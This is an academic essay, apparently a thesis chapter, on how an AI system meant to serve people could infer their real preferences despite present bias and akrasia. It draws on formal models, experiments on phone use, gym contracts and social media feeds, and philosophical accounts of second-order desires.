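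A naive person expects to go on valuing things as she does now, so she buys a gym membership but then does not use it. A sophisticated person foresees that she would not use it and does not buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who buys the membership and exercises because she keeps to the preferences she had at the start. All three have the same rewards and discount them the same way. A system that ignored these differences might conclude that the sophisticated person does not care about fitness.

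Present bias differs from akrasia. The formula gives writing a low value in the evening, but this value could be either Ana's opinion or only the strength of her motivation. If it is her opinion, she changes her mind every evening and is never akratic. If her opinion stays the same and only her motivation follows the formula, she is akratic whenever she gives in. She makes the same choices either way. Akrasia can also occur without present bias. A man who thinks it best to leave his brother some money, but cuts him out of the will from spite, acts against his judgement even though the money would not change hands for years.

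### Writing or browsing

Suppose that each evening Ana can either write or browse videos. Writing has a value of −6 that evening and 10 the next day, while browsing has a value of 0. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. In the evening, writing is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 to her, so she prefers to browse. If she chooses a day ahead, both of writing's effects are in the future, so it is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2 and she prefers to write.

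Suppose also that her choices are noisy. With only two options, the exponential formula for noisy choice takes a form called logistic choice:

P(write) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(write) − V(browse))))

If writing and browsing are equally good, the probability that Ana writes is 50%. Each extra unit of value in favour of writing multiplies the odds of writing by e, or about 2.7. The noise parameter, β in the earlier formula, is 1 here, and β now stands only for present bias. Ana browses on 73% of evenings, but when she chooses a day ahead, she picks writing 88% of the time.

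Suppose a system that assumes no present bias sees only the evenings. It can explain them by inferring that Ana values browsing 1 more than writing. This model fits the evenings exactly as well as the true one, and watching more evenings will not change that. But without the bias, Ana would value writing 4 more than browsing. When the system averages over people, it counts her as slightly favouring browsing, although by the standard of her advance choices she strongly favours writing.

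The system also cannot treat the lapses as random mistakes, because the formula always makes the better option more likely. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post on AI control, lists procrastination first among human failings that are hard to model as true preferences plus noise.

Advance choices can separate models that agree about the evenings. In each row of this table, writing costs 6 and δ is 1.

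| β | Benefit of writing | Value in the evening | Evenings spent browsing | Value a day ahead | Picks writing a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 5 | −1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 10 | −1 | 73% | +2 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 20 | −1 | 73% | +3.5 | 97% |

Each time Ana picks writing a day ahead, the odds of the second row against the first rise by a factor of about 3.3 (0.88 divided by 0.27). Five such choices in a row raise them nearly 380-fold. Each time she picks browsing, the odds fall by a factor of about 6.

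Ana's choices could have other explanations, such as a false belief about how tired she will be. Suppose she has no present bias and the benefit of writing is 5, but she always expects the cost to be 3 and finds in the evening that it is 6. She would still value writing at 2 a day ahead and at −1 in the evening. To distinguish this from present bias, the system could ask her to predict the effort, or watch whether her advance choices change as she gains experience.

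It also matters whether her advance choice is binding. If she can cancel it in the evening, she may pick writing only because having a plan is pleasant. The amount she would pay to be bound is better evidence. A sophisticated Ana knows that she will write on only 27% of evenings if left free, so a day ahead, a plan she can cancel is worth 0.27 × 2, or about 0.5, to her. A binding plan is worth 2, so she would pay up to about 1.5 for it. A naive Ana expects to write 88% of the time without one and would pay only about 0.2. Refusing to pay is therefore poor evidence that someone has no present bias.

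### When the system already knows the bias

A system could not recover Ana's preferences from her evenings even if psychologists told it the value of β. Suppose β is 0.5. Writing is then worth −1 in the evening if it has a cost of 6 and a benefit of 10, but also if it has a cost of 1 and no benefit. Ana browses in both cases, though she would write in the first if she had no bias and is right to browse in the second.

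Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They consider naive, sophisticated and resolute agents who choose logistically in an environment where every sequence of choices ends. Their result requires only that the agent's choices affect which situation comes next, and that the agent discounts the next step by a different amount than the steady discounter whose behaviour the system wants to work out. Then for any reward function, there is another that makes the agent behave in exactly the same way but gives the steady discounter a different best policy. Unlimited data from that environment would not let the system tell the two reward functions apart, even if it knew the discount function, the noise and the agent's type.

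They also prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents reveals only how much better each option is than the others in the same situation, as the agent values them at that moment. This is enough to work out the best policy if the agent discounts steadily and at the rate the system uses, but not if the agent has present bias, because the values then already contain the bias and the system cannot uniquely separate it from the options' benefits and drawbacks.

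The theorem also applies to environments that include advance choices. Its reward functions can depend on the situation, so writing that Ana committed to yesterday could be worth more or less to her than writing she decides on tonight. The table leaves out this possibility because it uses the same cost and benefit in both cases. That seems reasonable for a thesis, but the system has to assume it. The theorem shows only that a rival reward function exists, not that it is plausible.

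Economists have studied whether data can reveal β and δ. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) consider sophisticated agents whose circumstances change in ways that affect a choice's later consequences but not its immediate value. For example, Ana might learn that a finished chapter will help her get a job, which makes writing tonight more worthwhile but no easier. They find that such changes are usually enough to determine both factors in principle, but that precise estimates are hard to get because the changes capture preference reversals poorly. Advance choices record these reversals directly.

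### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues built an early program that accounted for present bias when it inferred preferences. In their examples, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find a meal. A naive walker who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route there, passes a donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the donuts. The naive route makes little sense as a plan for reaching either place, since it ends at a donut shop when another branch of the chain is closer to the start. The route therefore contains information that a count of meals would leave out.

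The program considers many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about which shops are open, how steeply they discount the future, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each one's probability given the route. From the naive route, it infers that either the choices were very noisy or the walker was naive. If he was naive, he likes the café more than the donuts, since he set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

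In another example the walker eats donuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. A model that leaves out the bias infers that he prefers donuts and has to treat the trip to the café as an accident.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with people. In one experiment, 120 people saw the walker choose the café twice and then rated explanations for a new route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. In a second experiment, people saw a single route and knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer shop was open, or ordinary preferences, such as liking one branch better. The program also ranked temptation below those explanations. In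 a third experiment, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

These results suggest that people recognise temptation when they have other evidence of what someone wants, and often explain the behaviour differently when they do not. The third experiment gives weaker support than it appears to, because its margin of error was 7 percentage points and the result is therefore consistent with an even split. Because the walkers were invented, the experiments could show only that the program's inferences matched people's, not that either were right about anyone's preferences. Evans and colleagues said that the field needed a standard other than human judgement.

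### Longer sessions, worse evenings

Many online services have far more data than a few walks to lunch, but most of it records behaviour in the moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. They assume in their model that the service aims only to make its users better off, which makes the model a good test for Freeman's scheme, whose machine is supposed to have a similar aim.

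In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two systems in her mind control what she does. System 2 looks ahead. It gets an average value v̄ from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. An item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. System 1 reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability p, an item is so moreish that system 1 goes straight on to the next, whatever system 2 wants. The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected net benefit to system 2, S, are

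E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the part after system 2 wants to stop. If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 does not open the app.

Suppose v̄ is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If nothing is moreish, Ana watches 5 videos on average and gains 2.5. The service could raise the average to 7.5 by making the videos more interesting, with q at about 0.87, which would raise her gain to 3.75. It could also reach 7.5 by making the same videos moreish, with p at about 0.71, which would reduce her gain to zero. A service that measures only session length cannot tell these changes apart. If it makes the videos any more moreish beyond that point, Ana suddenly stops using the service, even though her sessions had been getting longer.

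Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable to users as it becomes more moreish. Up to a point, both session length and benefit may rise, and after that only session length does. They assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. If they are right, Ana's decisions about whether to open the app are better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays.

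*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses a similar division, in which system 2 decides whether to watch a recommended item and system 1 decides for how long. It studies how far ahead a user must look to align the algorithm with her interests, for instance by refusing a tempting video tonight so that the service recommends better ones later. This leaves much of the work to the user, who may not see the need for it if she is naive.

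*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that system 2 controls each choice with a fixed probability α and always takes its favourite option. Otherwise system 1 chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to each option's appeal. If α is 0.2, Ana will browse on 73% of evenings if system 2 favours writing and system 1 browses 91% of the time when it chooses, or if system 2 favours browsing and system 1 browses 66% of the time. Varying the options would help distinguish these two cases. Adding a third option makes system 1 choose each of the other two less often, but it changes system 2's choice only if it becomes the new favourite.

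*Recommended Selves* (2026) makes the more basic objection that behaviour such as watch time barely counts as action or decision. It argues that recommender systems rely on signals that correlate poorly with second-order desires (desires about which desires to have or act on). If Ana lets the next video start without deciding anything, Davidson's first principle does not apply, because that principle concerns what people do intentionally. Her watch time then shows little about what she wants, let alone what she thinks best.

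### Measuring temptation on phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how far people's phone use departs from what they choose in advance. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

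A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it in advance, as Ana did. When people reached a limit, some could extend it at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it. Independently of this, the experimenters offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

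Nobody paid participants to set limits on their app use, but 78% of those who could set them still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. Access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The limits people set would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use, but the actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people later extended them. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests that many of them foresaw the problem. They did not foresee all of it, since people with neither limits nor payments used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted.

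Allcott and colleagues represent temptation as extra value that people place on each hour of use when they choose but not when they plan. They use the payment to estimate that value in dollars. An incentive of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so temptation had about the same effect as a subsidy of $1.09 an hour. By the same conversion, the 6 minutes that people failed to predict correspond to 27 cents an hour, so they underestimated temptation by about a quarter.

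Habit makes the effect larger. People who had received the payment still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Giving in today therefore makes it harder to resist later. Allowing for this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%.

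That figure depends more on the model than the 16% does. The model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as habits fade, but in the experiment it shrank slightly. The participants were also volunteers early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. But the estimate is conservative in assuming that limits remove all temptation, since people often extended them. Most of the alternative assumptions Allcott and colleagues tried gave a larger effect.

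People also differ widely from the average. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. According to the model, self-control problems add more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of people but less than 10 minutes for 26%. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) gives the second figure as 22%. A system that assumed everyone had the average bias would mistake some people's considered choices for lapses.

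A system that ignored the bias would overestimate how much time people want to spend on the apps, but one that concluded they would rather not have the apps would probably be more wrong. The 2026 brief estimates that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what individual platforms are worth to their users there range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The brief also warns that platforms have changed since 2020, especially with the growth of short videos.

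The experiment shows that people's later choices differ from the ones they made in advance, but it doesn't show what they thought as they scrolled. They may have been akratic, or they may have changed their minds each day and regretted it afterwards. The experimenters sent text messages asking whether people had used their phones mindlessly or found it easy to control their screen time. But those questions were about the past day, so someone who reported a lapse may have seen nothing wrong with it at the time.

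## Which of two conflicting preferences is the real one

Ana usually chooses writing when she plans her evening a day ahead, but when the evening comes she usually browses. A system that assigns her a single utility for each outcome needs a rule for which of these preferences to record. The rule could use what she does at the time, what she sincerely says she wants, or which of her desires she wants to act on. Freeman suggested another test: whether she would accept a cure for her akrasia.

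### What she does

The economist Bryan Caplan judges what people prefer by what they do. If a person is able to do either of two things, he holds that she really prefers the one she does. By this criterion, Ana prefers browsing on most evenings. Caplan attributes talk like hers about the thesis to social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. Writing on the economics website Econlib in 2007, he described a man who has lost his wife and children because of his drinking. The man gets some pity if he says he was a fool, but he horrifies people if he says he likes whiskey better than his family. He can go on drinking either way, so he has a reason to express regret whether or not he feels any.

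Caplan relies on a distinction from consumer theory between constraints and preferences. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who has argued with Caplan about this for years, illustrates the distinction in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) with someone who doesn't buy a Ferrari, either because she can't afford it (a constraint) or because she doesn't want it (a preference). To tell them apart, Caplan asks whether a strong enough incentive would change the behaviour. Ana would write if someone held a gun to her head, so in his view nothing prevents her from writing and she must prefer the videos. On Econlib (2018) he compared "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", which usually means the speaker would rather do something else.

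Too few things count as constraints under the gun test. A commenter on Alexander's earlier post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) repeated the objection that someone with a broken foot could also climb a flight of stairs at gunpoint.

In *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, Sripada (2022) explains how an incentive can work on a person whose control is limited. Caplan assumes that people always do what they most strongly want. On Sripada's model, urges, habits and shifts of attention lead to action unless the person suppresses them to serve her goals. Psychologists study this suppression with tasks such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue, which requires people to hold back from reading the word. Suppression takes effort and uses capacities that people also need for planning and solving problems. Someone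 with obsessive-compulsive disorder can resist any single urge to wash her hands, and would do so at gunpoint. But the urges come dozens or hundreds of times a day, and resisting all of them is too great a burden.

Ana may have a milder version of the same difficulty. She could skip any one video, but the app offers another every few minutes. However, Sripada was writing about mental disorders, and he accepts that in most ordinary situations we can safely infer what people want from what they do. He also leaves open how to compare the strength of a goal with the strength of an urge. His model shows that how Ana spends her evenings could mislead an observer, but it doesn't show that she most wants to write.

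Another weakness of using acts as the criterion is that Ana's acts conflict. Picking writing a day ahead is an act, and so is paying for a plan she can't cancel. Caplan's criterion favours browsing only if a choice at eight in the evening counts for more than one made the day before, and the idea that acts reveal preferences gives no reason to think it does. Caplan replies that few people pay to bind themselves, which also challenges Freeman's test.

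### What she says she wants

Many people would instead say that the real preference is the one a person sincerely reports, which for Ana is writing. Alexander argued in 2009 that this view and Caplan's, which he called the Naive Theory and the Cynic's Theory of akrasia, describe the same facts. According to the Naive Theory, Ana really wants to write, but something unconscious takes over her actions. According to the Cynic's Theory, she really wants to browse, but her conscious mind supplies more respectable thoughts. In both, the conscious mind determines what she says and the unconscious mind determines what she does. The theories differ only in which preference they call real, and therefore in whether Ana needs help to change her evenings or help to stop feeling bad about them.

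This argument works only if Ana believes what she says. Alexander thought people usually do. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and he pointed out that dieters don't take out the cupcakes as soon as nobody is looking. Caplan's drinker, by contrast, seems to know he prefers whiskey and to hide it. That version of the Cynic's Theory predicts that people will do little to change when they have no audience. A system could check whether Ana blocks video sites on a computer that only she uses. If she does, she is probably sincere, and the remaining disagreement is about which preference to support.

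Alexander sided with the conscious preference. He wrote that conscious minds can be rational, take account of morality and have experiences, and that unconscious minds do none of this. A commenter objected that all his evidence came from his conscious mind. Alexander answered that anyone could dismiss any reasoned belief this way, and he gave examples of the unconscious doing badly by almost everybody's standards. His own unconscious made him flee haunted mansions although he had concluded that there were no ghosts, and because he has obsessive-compulsive disorder, it sometimes made him feel he had to close a door eighty-two times.

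Other cases count against treating the conscious preference as the real one. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. A system that followed what he says he wants would help him suppress desires that most people consider harmless. Watson also observes that someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may go on saying so, and feeling guilty, after she has stopped seeing any justification for that belief. Her words then express her upbringing rather than her present judgement, and a system that relies only on what she says might not detect this.

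A commenter who went by PJ argued that people have one set of preferences, not two minds to choose between, and that both what they say and what they do serve those preferences. If the best compromise Ana has found is to praise writing and then browse, she will do both. To PJ, the unconscious is only whatever she isn't paying attention to at the moment. PJ advised finding out what she gets from browsing and looking for a better way to provide it. This is good advice for a machine meant to help her. If Ana browses because she is exhausted, an hour's sleep might do more for her than a faster video service or a quiet room. But her aims may still compete after she has understood them, and PJ's account gives no way to decide between them. Alexander replied that people want some things and also want to want them, and that they would do more of these things if they had unlimited willpower.

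### Which desire she wants to act on

Harry Frankfurt had worked out a version of Alexander's distinction decades earlier. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt was more interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. In one of his examples, which could describe Ana, a man wants to concentrate on his work and wants that desire to be what drives him. He already has the desire, so the only question is whether it will prevail.

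On this criterion, Ana's real preference is for writing if she wants to act on her desire to write. This distinguishes her from a flatmate who browses just as much and has no wish to be different. Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that this addict can meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may be clever at getting what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on. If Ana is a wanton about her evenings, the criterion does not identify either preference as the real one.

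Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Suppose Ana wants to act on her desire to write, but also wants to be a person who acts on her desire to relax without guilt. Both are second-order volitions. A third-order desire could favour one of them, but she might have conflicting third-order desires too, or not care. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, which leaves no question to ask at any higher level. Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. He added that if commitment is what matters, Ana can commit herself to writing without forming any desire about her desires.

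Watson distinguishes between valuing and desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and aims she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. Together with her beliefs, they lead her to a judgement about what to do. People usually begin by asking which course of action is worth taking, and they want their desire for it to prevail because they judge it worth taking. If this is right, Ana's second-order volitions result from her values. That would explain why Frankfurt's criterion so often gives a sensible answer, and why it fails for someone whose second-order volitions come from somewhere else, such as her upbringing.

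Watson admits that the difference is hard to describe in terms of behaviour, because valuing something partly consists of wanting it and being inclined to pursue it. If Ana never felt inclined to write, we would doubt that she valued writing. Her advance choices remove that doubt, but they don't prove that she values writing more than browsing. The system could ask her, but it would have to choose when. Watson points out that a desire can affect someone's view of what is good for as long as it lasts. Ana may sincerely defend her evening off at eight o'clock and reject the same defence at noon. If the designers prefer her noon answer because she is calmer then, they have already decided that calm judgement is the better guide.

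### Whether she would take a cure

On Freeman's test, Ana really wants to write if she would accept a cure for her akrasia. The test assumes that she would accept because she wants to write, not to please whoever offers the cure, and that she would refuse only because she doesn't want to write, not because she doubts the cure will work. It also assumes that her answer wouldn't depend on when she was asked. No cure for akrasia is available, so the system has to rely on how people respond to the closest substitute, a commitment device, which is an arrangement that lets them restrict or penalise their own later choices.

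Caplan considers the weak demand for such devices strong evidence for his view. In 2007 he predicted that stickK, a company whose customers agree to lose money if they miss a goal, would remain a niche business. In 2014 he reported on Econlib that its customers had put about $17 million at stake, which was impressive for a start-up but tiny by national standards. He asked how much smokers could care about quitting if they weren't willing to do a weekly cheek swab.

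Caplan's prediction was correct, but there are other reasons to turn down a contract. An Econlib reader pointed out in 2007 that a contract raises the stakes but gives no other help. Someone who already has every reason to change, and fails anyway, may simply fail again and lose the money. Alexander objected that if some part of Ana's mind makes her browse against her judgement, the same part may keep her from signing up, so her refusal adds no evidence beyond her evening browsing. Demand for self-control also isn't always weak. Another Econlib reader mentioned Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members step on a scale in front of each other.

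People who accept a commitment device are not much easier to interpret. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option could never pay more, so the obvious reason to choose it was to make oneself exercise. Many people chose it, although Carrera and colleagues estimate that it left them worse off on average.

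| Visits required in four weeks | Share who chose the contract | Average loss to those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 | 32% | $10.51 |

Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only if the participant went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% of participants chose it, depending on the threshold. Nearly half of those who chose a contract for at least a certain number of visits also chose, separately, the contract for fewer than that number. A wish for more self-control cannot explain both choices. Simple misreading does not explain them either, because participants who expected to make many visits correctly thought that they would meet the first kind of contract and fail the second.

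People probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or felt some pressure to say yes. This pressure resembles Caplan's social desirability bias, but here it affects what people choose as well as what they say. Choices can therefore suffer from the same distortion that makes Caplan distrust what people say they want.

Refusals were misleading too. Telling some participants how often they had gone to the gym, and that members tend to overestimate how often they will go, made them 8 percentage points less likely to commit to more visits. Learning about their own shortfall should have made them keener if people refuse because they don't want to change. They may have realised that they could easily miss the target and lose the $80, as 35% of those who took a contract did. In one part of the experiment, Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-visit contract at random. It raised attendance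 by 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it and by 4.0 among people who had not.

Experiments on other behaviour give similar reasons for caution. *When Commitment Fails* reports an experiment in which low-income bank clients designed their own savings plans and chose their own penalties for missing a payment. On average they saved much more at the bank, but 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them to the plan. *Conquering the inner couch potato* describes tasks in which people could commit in advance to waiting or making an effort for a larger reward. They often did, but the pattern of their choices suggested that they were trying to maximise their motivation rather than guard against a failure of willpower. A person can therefore accept a commitment device without thinking that she is weak-willed.

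Carrera and colleagues found that what people would pay for an incentive is a better measure. Suppose Ana expects to go to the gym 8 times in four weeks. An offer of an extra $1 per visit would then earn her about $8. If she would give up $10 for the offer, the other $2 suggests that she also values the change it would make in her behaviour. On average, participants valued each extra dollar per visit at $2.01 more than the money they expected from it, and they expected it to lead to 0.67 more visits, so they were willing to pay about $3.00 for each additional visit. A more cautious calculation, which leaves out the first dollar in case people felt they ought to want some incentive, gives $1.78. Unlike the demand for contracts, this measure rose when participants learned that members overestimate their attendance.

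This is close to what Freeman wanted to know, because such an incentive carries no risk of a penalty. The measure is good evidence that gym members as a group want to exercise more than they do. For any one person it is very noisy, and 34% of the individual measurements were negative, as if the participant would have paid to exercise less. Freeman's system needs a utility function for each person, so an average over gym members would give it little information about Ana.

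A real cure would avoid most of these problems, but somebody would have to decide what counts as one. Suppose one pill removed the appeal of the videos and another removed Ana's belief that she ought to be writing, so that either would end the conflict. Offering her only the first would presuppose that the videos are the problem, so a fair test would let her choose between the pills. If she chose the first at noon and the second at eight in the evening, the test would only reproduce her conflict. But if she chose the first even at eight, with a video playing, that would be better evidence that she wants to write than anything in her record so far. Until such pills exist, the system can only ask her which one she would take, and her answer is an avowal.

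### Counting only choices that never conflict

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule in 2009 for economists who want to judge what is good for people without deciding which of their preferences are real. The rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

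In this formula, X is the set of available options and C(X, d) is what the person chooses from it. d stands for circumstances that may affect her choice but that the economist doesn't think make the options better or worse, such as the wording of the offer or the time at which she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel proved that rankings of this kind are never circular, even if the person's choices are.

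Ana has the same options on both occasions, and only the time of choosing differs. She picks writing when she chooses a day ahead and browsing when she chooses in the evening, so the rule cannot rank either above the other. If we apply the rule literally, it also cannot rank options for anyone whose choices are noisy, because one stray choice is enough to block a ranking.

Even without noise, the rule would not help Ana. Suppose writing has an immediate cost c and a benefit b the next day. A day ahead, she chooses writing if b is greater than c. In the evening she chooses it only if βb is greater than c, where β is her present bias. The rule is therefore silent whenever

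c < b < c/β

With a cost of 6 and a β of 0.5, the rule cannot rank writing against browsing when the benefit is between 6 and 12, and hers is 10. If the benefit were 13, she would choose writing on both occasions, and if it were 5, she would choose browsing on both, so the rule would rank her choice higher in either case. A stronger bias widens the range it cannot rank, so the rule gives the least guidance about the people with the greatest difficulty.

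Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to leave out choices that rest on a misunderstanding. An American visitor to London who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car has not shown a preference for being hit. But Ana knows what the videos are and what they will do to her thesis. To rank writing first, an economist would have to leave out her evening choices because of her present bias, which would settle the question before the rule was applied. Economists often do leave out choices for this reason. Carrera and colleagues estimate that present bias makes gym members disregard $4.39 of the long-run benefit of each visit, and they count this as a harm that members do to themselves.

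### Whether there is an inner rational agent

The criteria so far all assume that one of Ana's preferences could be the real one. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned this assumption in 2016. They argued that economists who correct people's choices for psychological errors picture each person as a rational agent, with consistent preferences, inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, economists who can identify the faults can remove them and recover what the inner agent prefers. Infante and his co-authors saw no reason to expect that consistent preferences would remain.

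Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention and reasoning, he may still find the cake more appealing when it is at the front. If he wants it more for that reason, he has not made a mistake, because no fact about cake determines how much he ought to want it. His preference depends on the display, and he may have no other preference that is independent of the display.

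The same could be true of Ana. If the thesis seems more important to her in the morning and rest seems more important in the evening, better reasoning may not show which view is mistaken. Her choices alone can't show whether she is akratic in the strict sense, but if she is, the objection is much weaker, because an economist who calls her browsing a lapse agrees with her.

Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that economists can correct people's preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. He seems right about simple mistakes. If a shopper picked up anchovies in error, we can say he wanted tuna without needing a theory of everything he prefers. The reply helps less with Ana, since nobody has identified a mistake that would explain her choices in the evening. Bernheim and Rangel's rule also avoids the objection, because it uses only choices and assumes nothing behind them, but it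 doesn't rank two options when a person's choices between them conflict.

Sripada's model suggests a position in between. The experiments he cites support a real difference between urges and goals. Goals last longer and are closely connected to a person's considered judgements. A system could recognise that finishing the thesis is one of Ana's goals and that watching the next video is an urge, even if her goals don't form a complete and consistent ranking of everything. This distinction would give the system a psychological fact to look for, but the system would still have to decide that goals should count for more.

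Sugden would rather not choose between a person's preferences. He thinks economists should judge policies by the opportunities they give people, since a person may want to be free to act on whatever preference she turns out to have. On this view, a system with enough resources should provide both the video service and the quiet room and let Ana decide each evening. What the system should do is less clear if she asks it to lock the video service until Friday, because she is using one opportunity to remove later ones.

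Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists have to choose between conflicting preferences and cannot settle the choice by calculating utility. He favors intentions, in Holton's sense, over passing desires because he thinks people are freer and more autonomous when they act on their commitments. He also discusses a hard case from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and the crew hold him down while the blacksmith closes the wound with a hot iron. Ahab begs them not to, but afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling pointed out that Ahab is grateful when he feels no pain and expects none, and said he did not know whether an hour of such pain is worse than death.

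Ana's plans raise a milder form of the same doubt. She is not making the effort of writing when she plans it a day ahead, or when she is pleased with a finished chapter. At those times she may give the effort too little weight, even if she gives it too much in the evening. Most people would still side with her plans, since the effort of an evening's writing is small and familiar. If a plan required years of misery, her complaints during those years would deserve more attention.

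### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have had to decide, for millions of users, whether to go by what people do or what they say they want, and have mostly gone by what people do. A feed that ranks posts by expected engagement treats a reply, a repost or a long pause as a sign that the user wants to see the post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared such a feed with users' stated preferences in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

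Overall, users rated posts from the engagement-based feed slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They rated its political posts lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those posts also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one. A system that inferred preferences from time spent would therefore favor it, and users' ratings contradict this only for political posts. Both rating differences are small, so for most posts it may not matter much which criterion a company uses.

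Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed from the ten posts each user most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-based feed. Almost all the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer posts by the user's political opponents. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

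This is some evidence that the users were sincere. If they had only been giving respectable answers, as Caplan might suspect, they would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents too. It also suggests that people prefer their own side even when they stop to answer a question, and not just on impulse. A company that switched from relying on what users do to relying on what they say they want might give them a calmer feed that is just as one-sided.

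Because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, many posts tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties against hostile posts instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility and favoured the user's own side no more than the other feeds did. That change reflects a judgement that some preferences deserve less weight, not a finding about what users really want. A designer would need the same kind of judgement to discount Ben's wish to see his neighbour humiliated.

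The experiment drew on only about twenty posts per user, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. Users might have welcomed polite posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more such posts. Users also rated each post straight after reading it, and nobody asked them again a week later.

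## What a stable preference must survive

Freeman wanted the system to act only on stable preferences. But almost any preference gives way under some change, so "stable" means little until we say which changes count. Let C be a set of changes, such as asking on another day or describing the options differently. A person's preference for A over B is stable over C if

A ≻ B after c, for every change c in C

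where A ≻ B means that she ranks A above B. This is a strict definition, because a single slip is enough to fail it. A looser one uses the share of changes that the preference survives:

share = (changes in C after which A ≻ B) / (all changes in C)

On this definition, the preference is stable if the share reaches some threshold, such as 80%.

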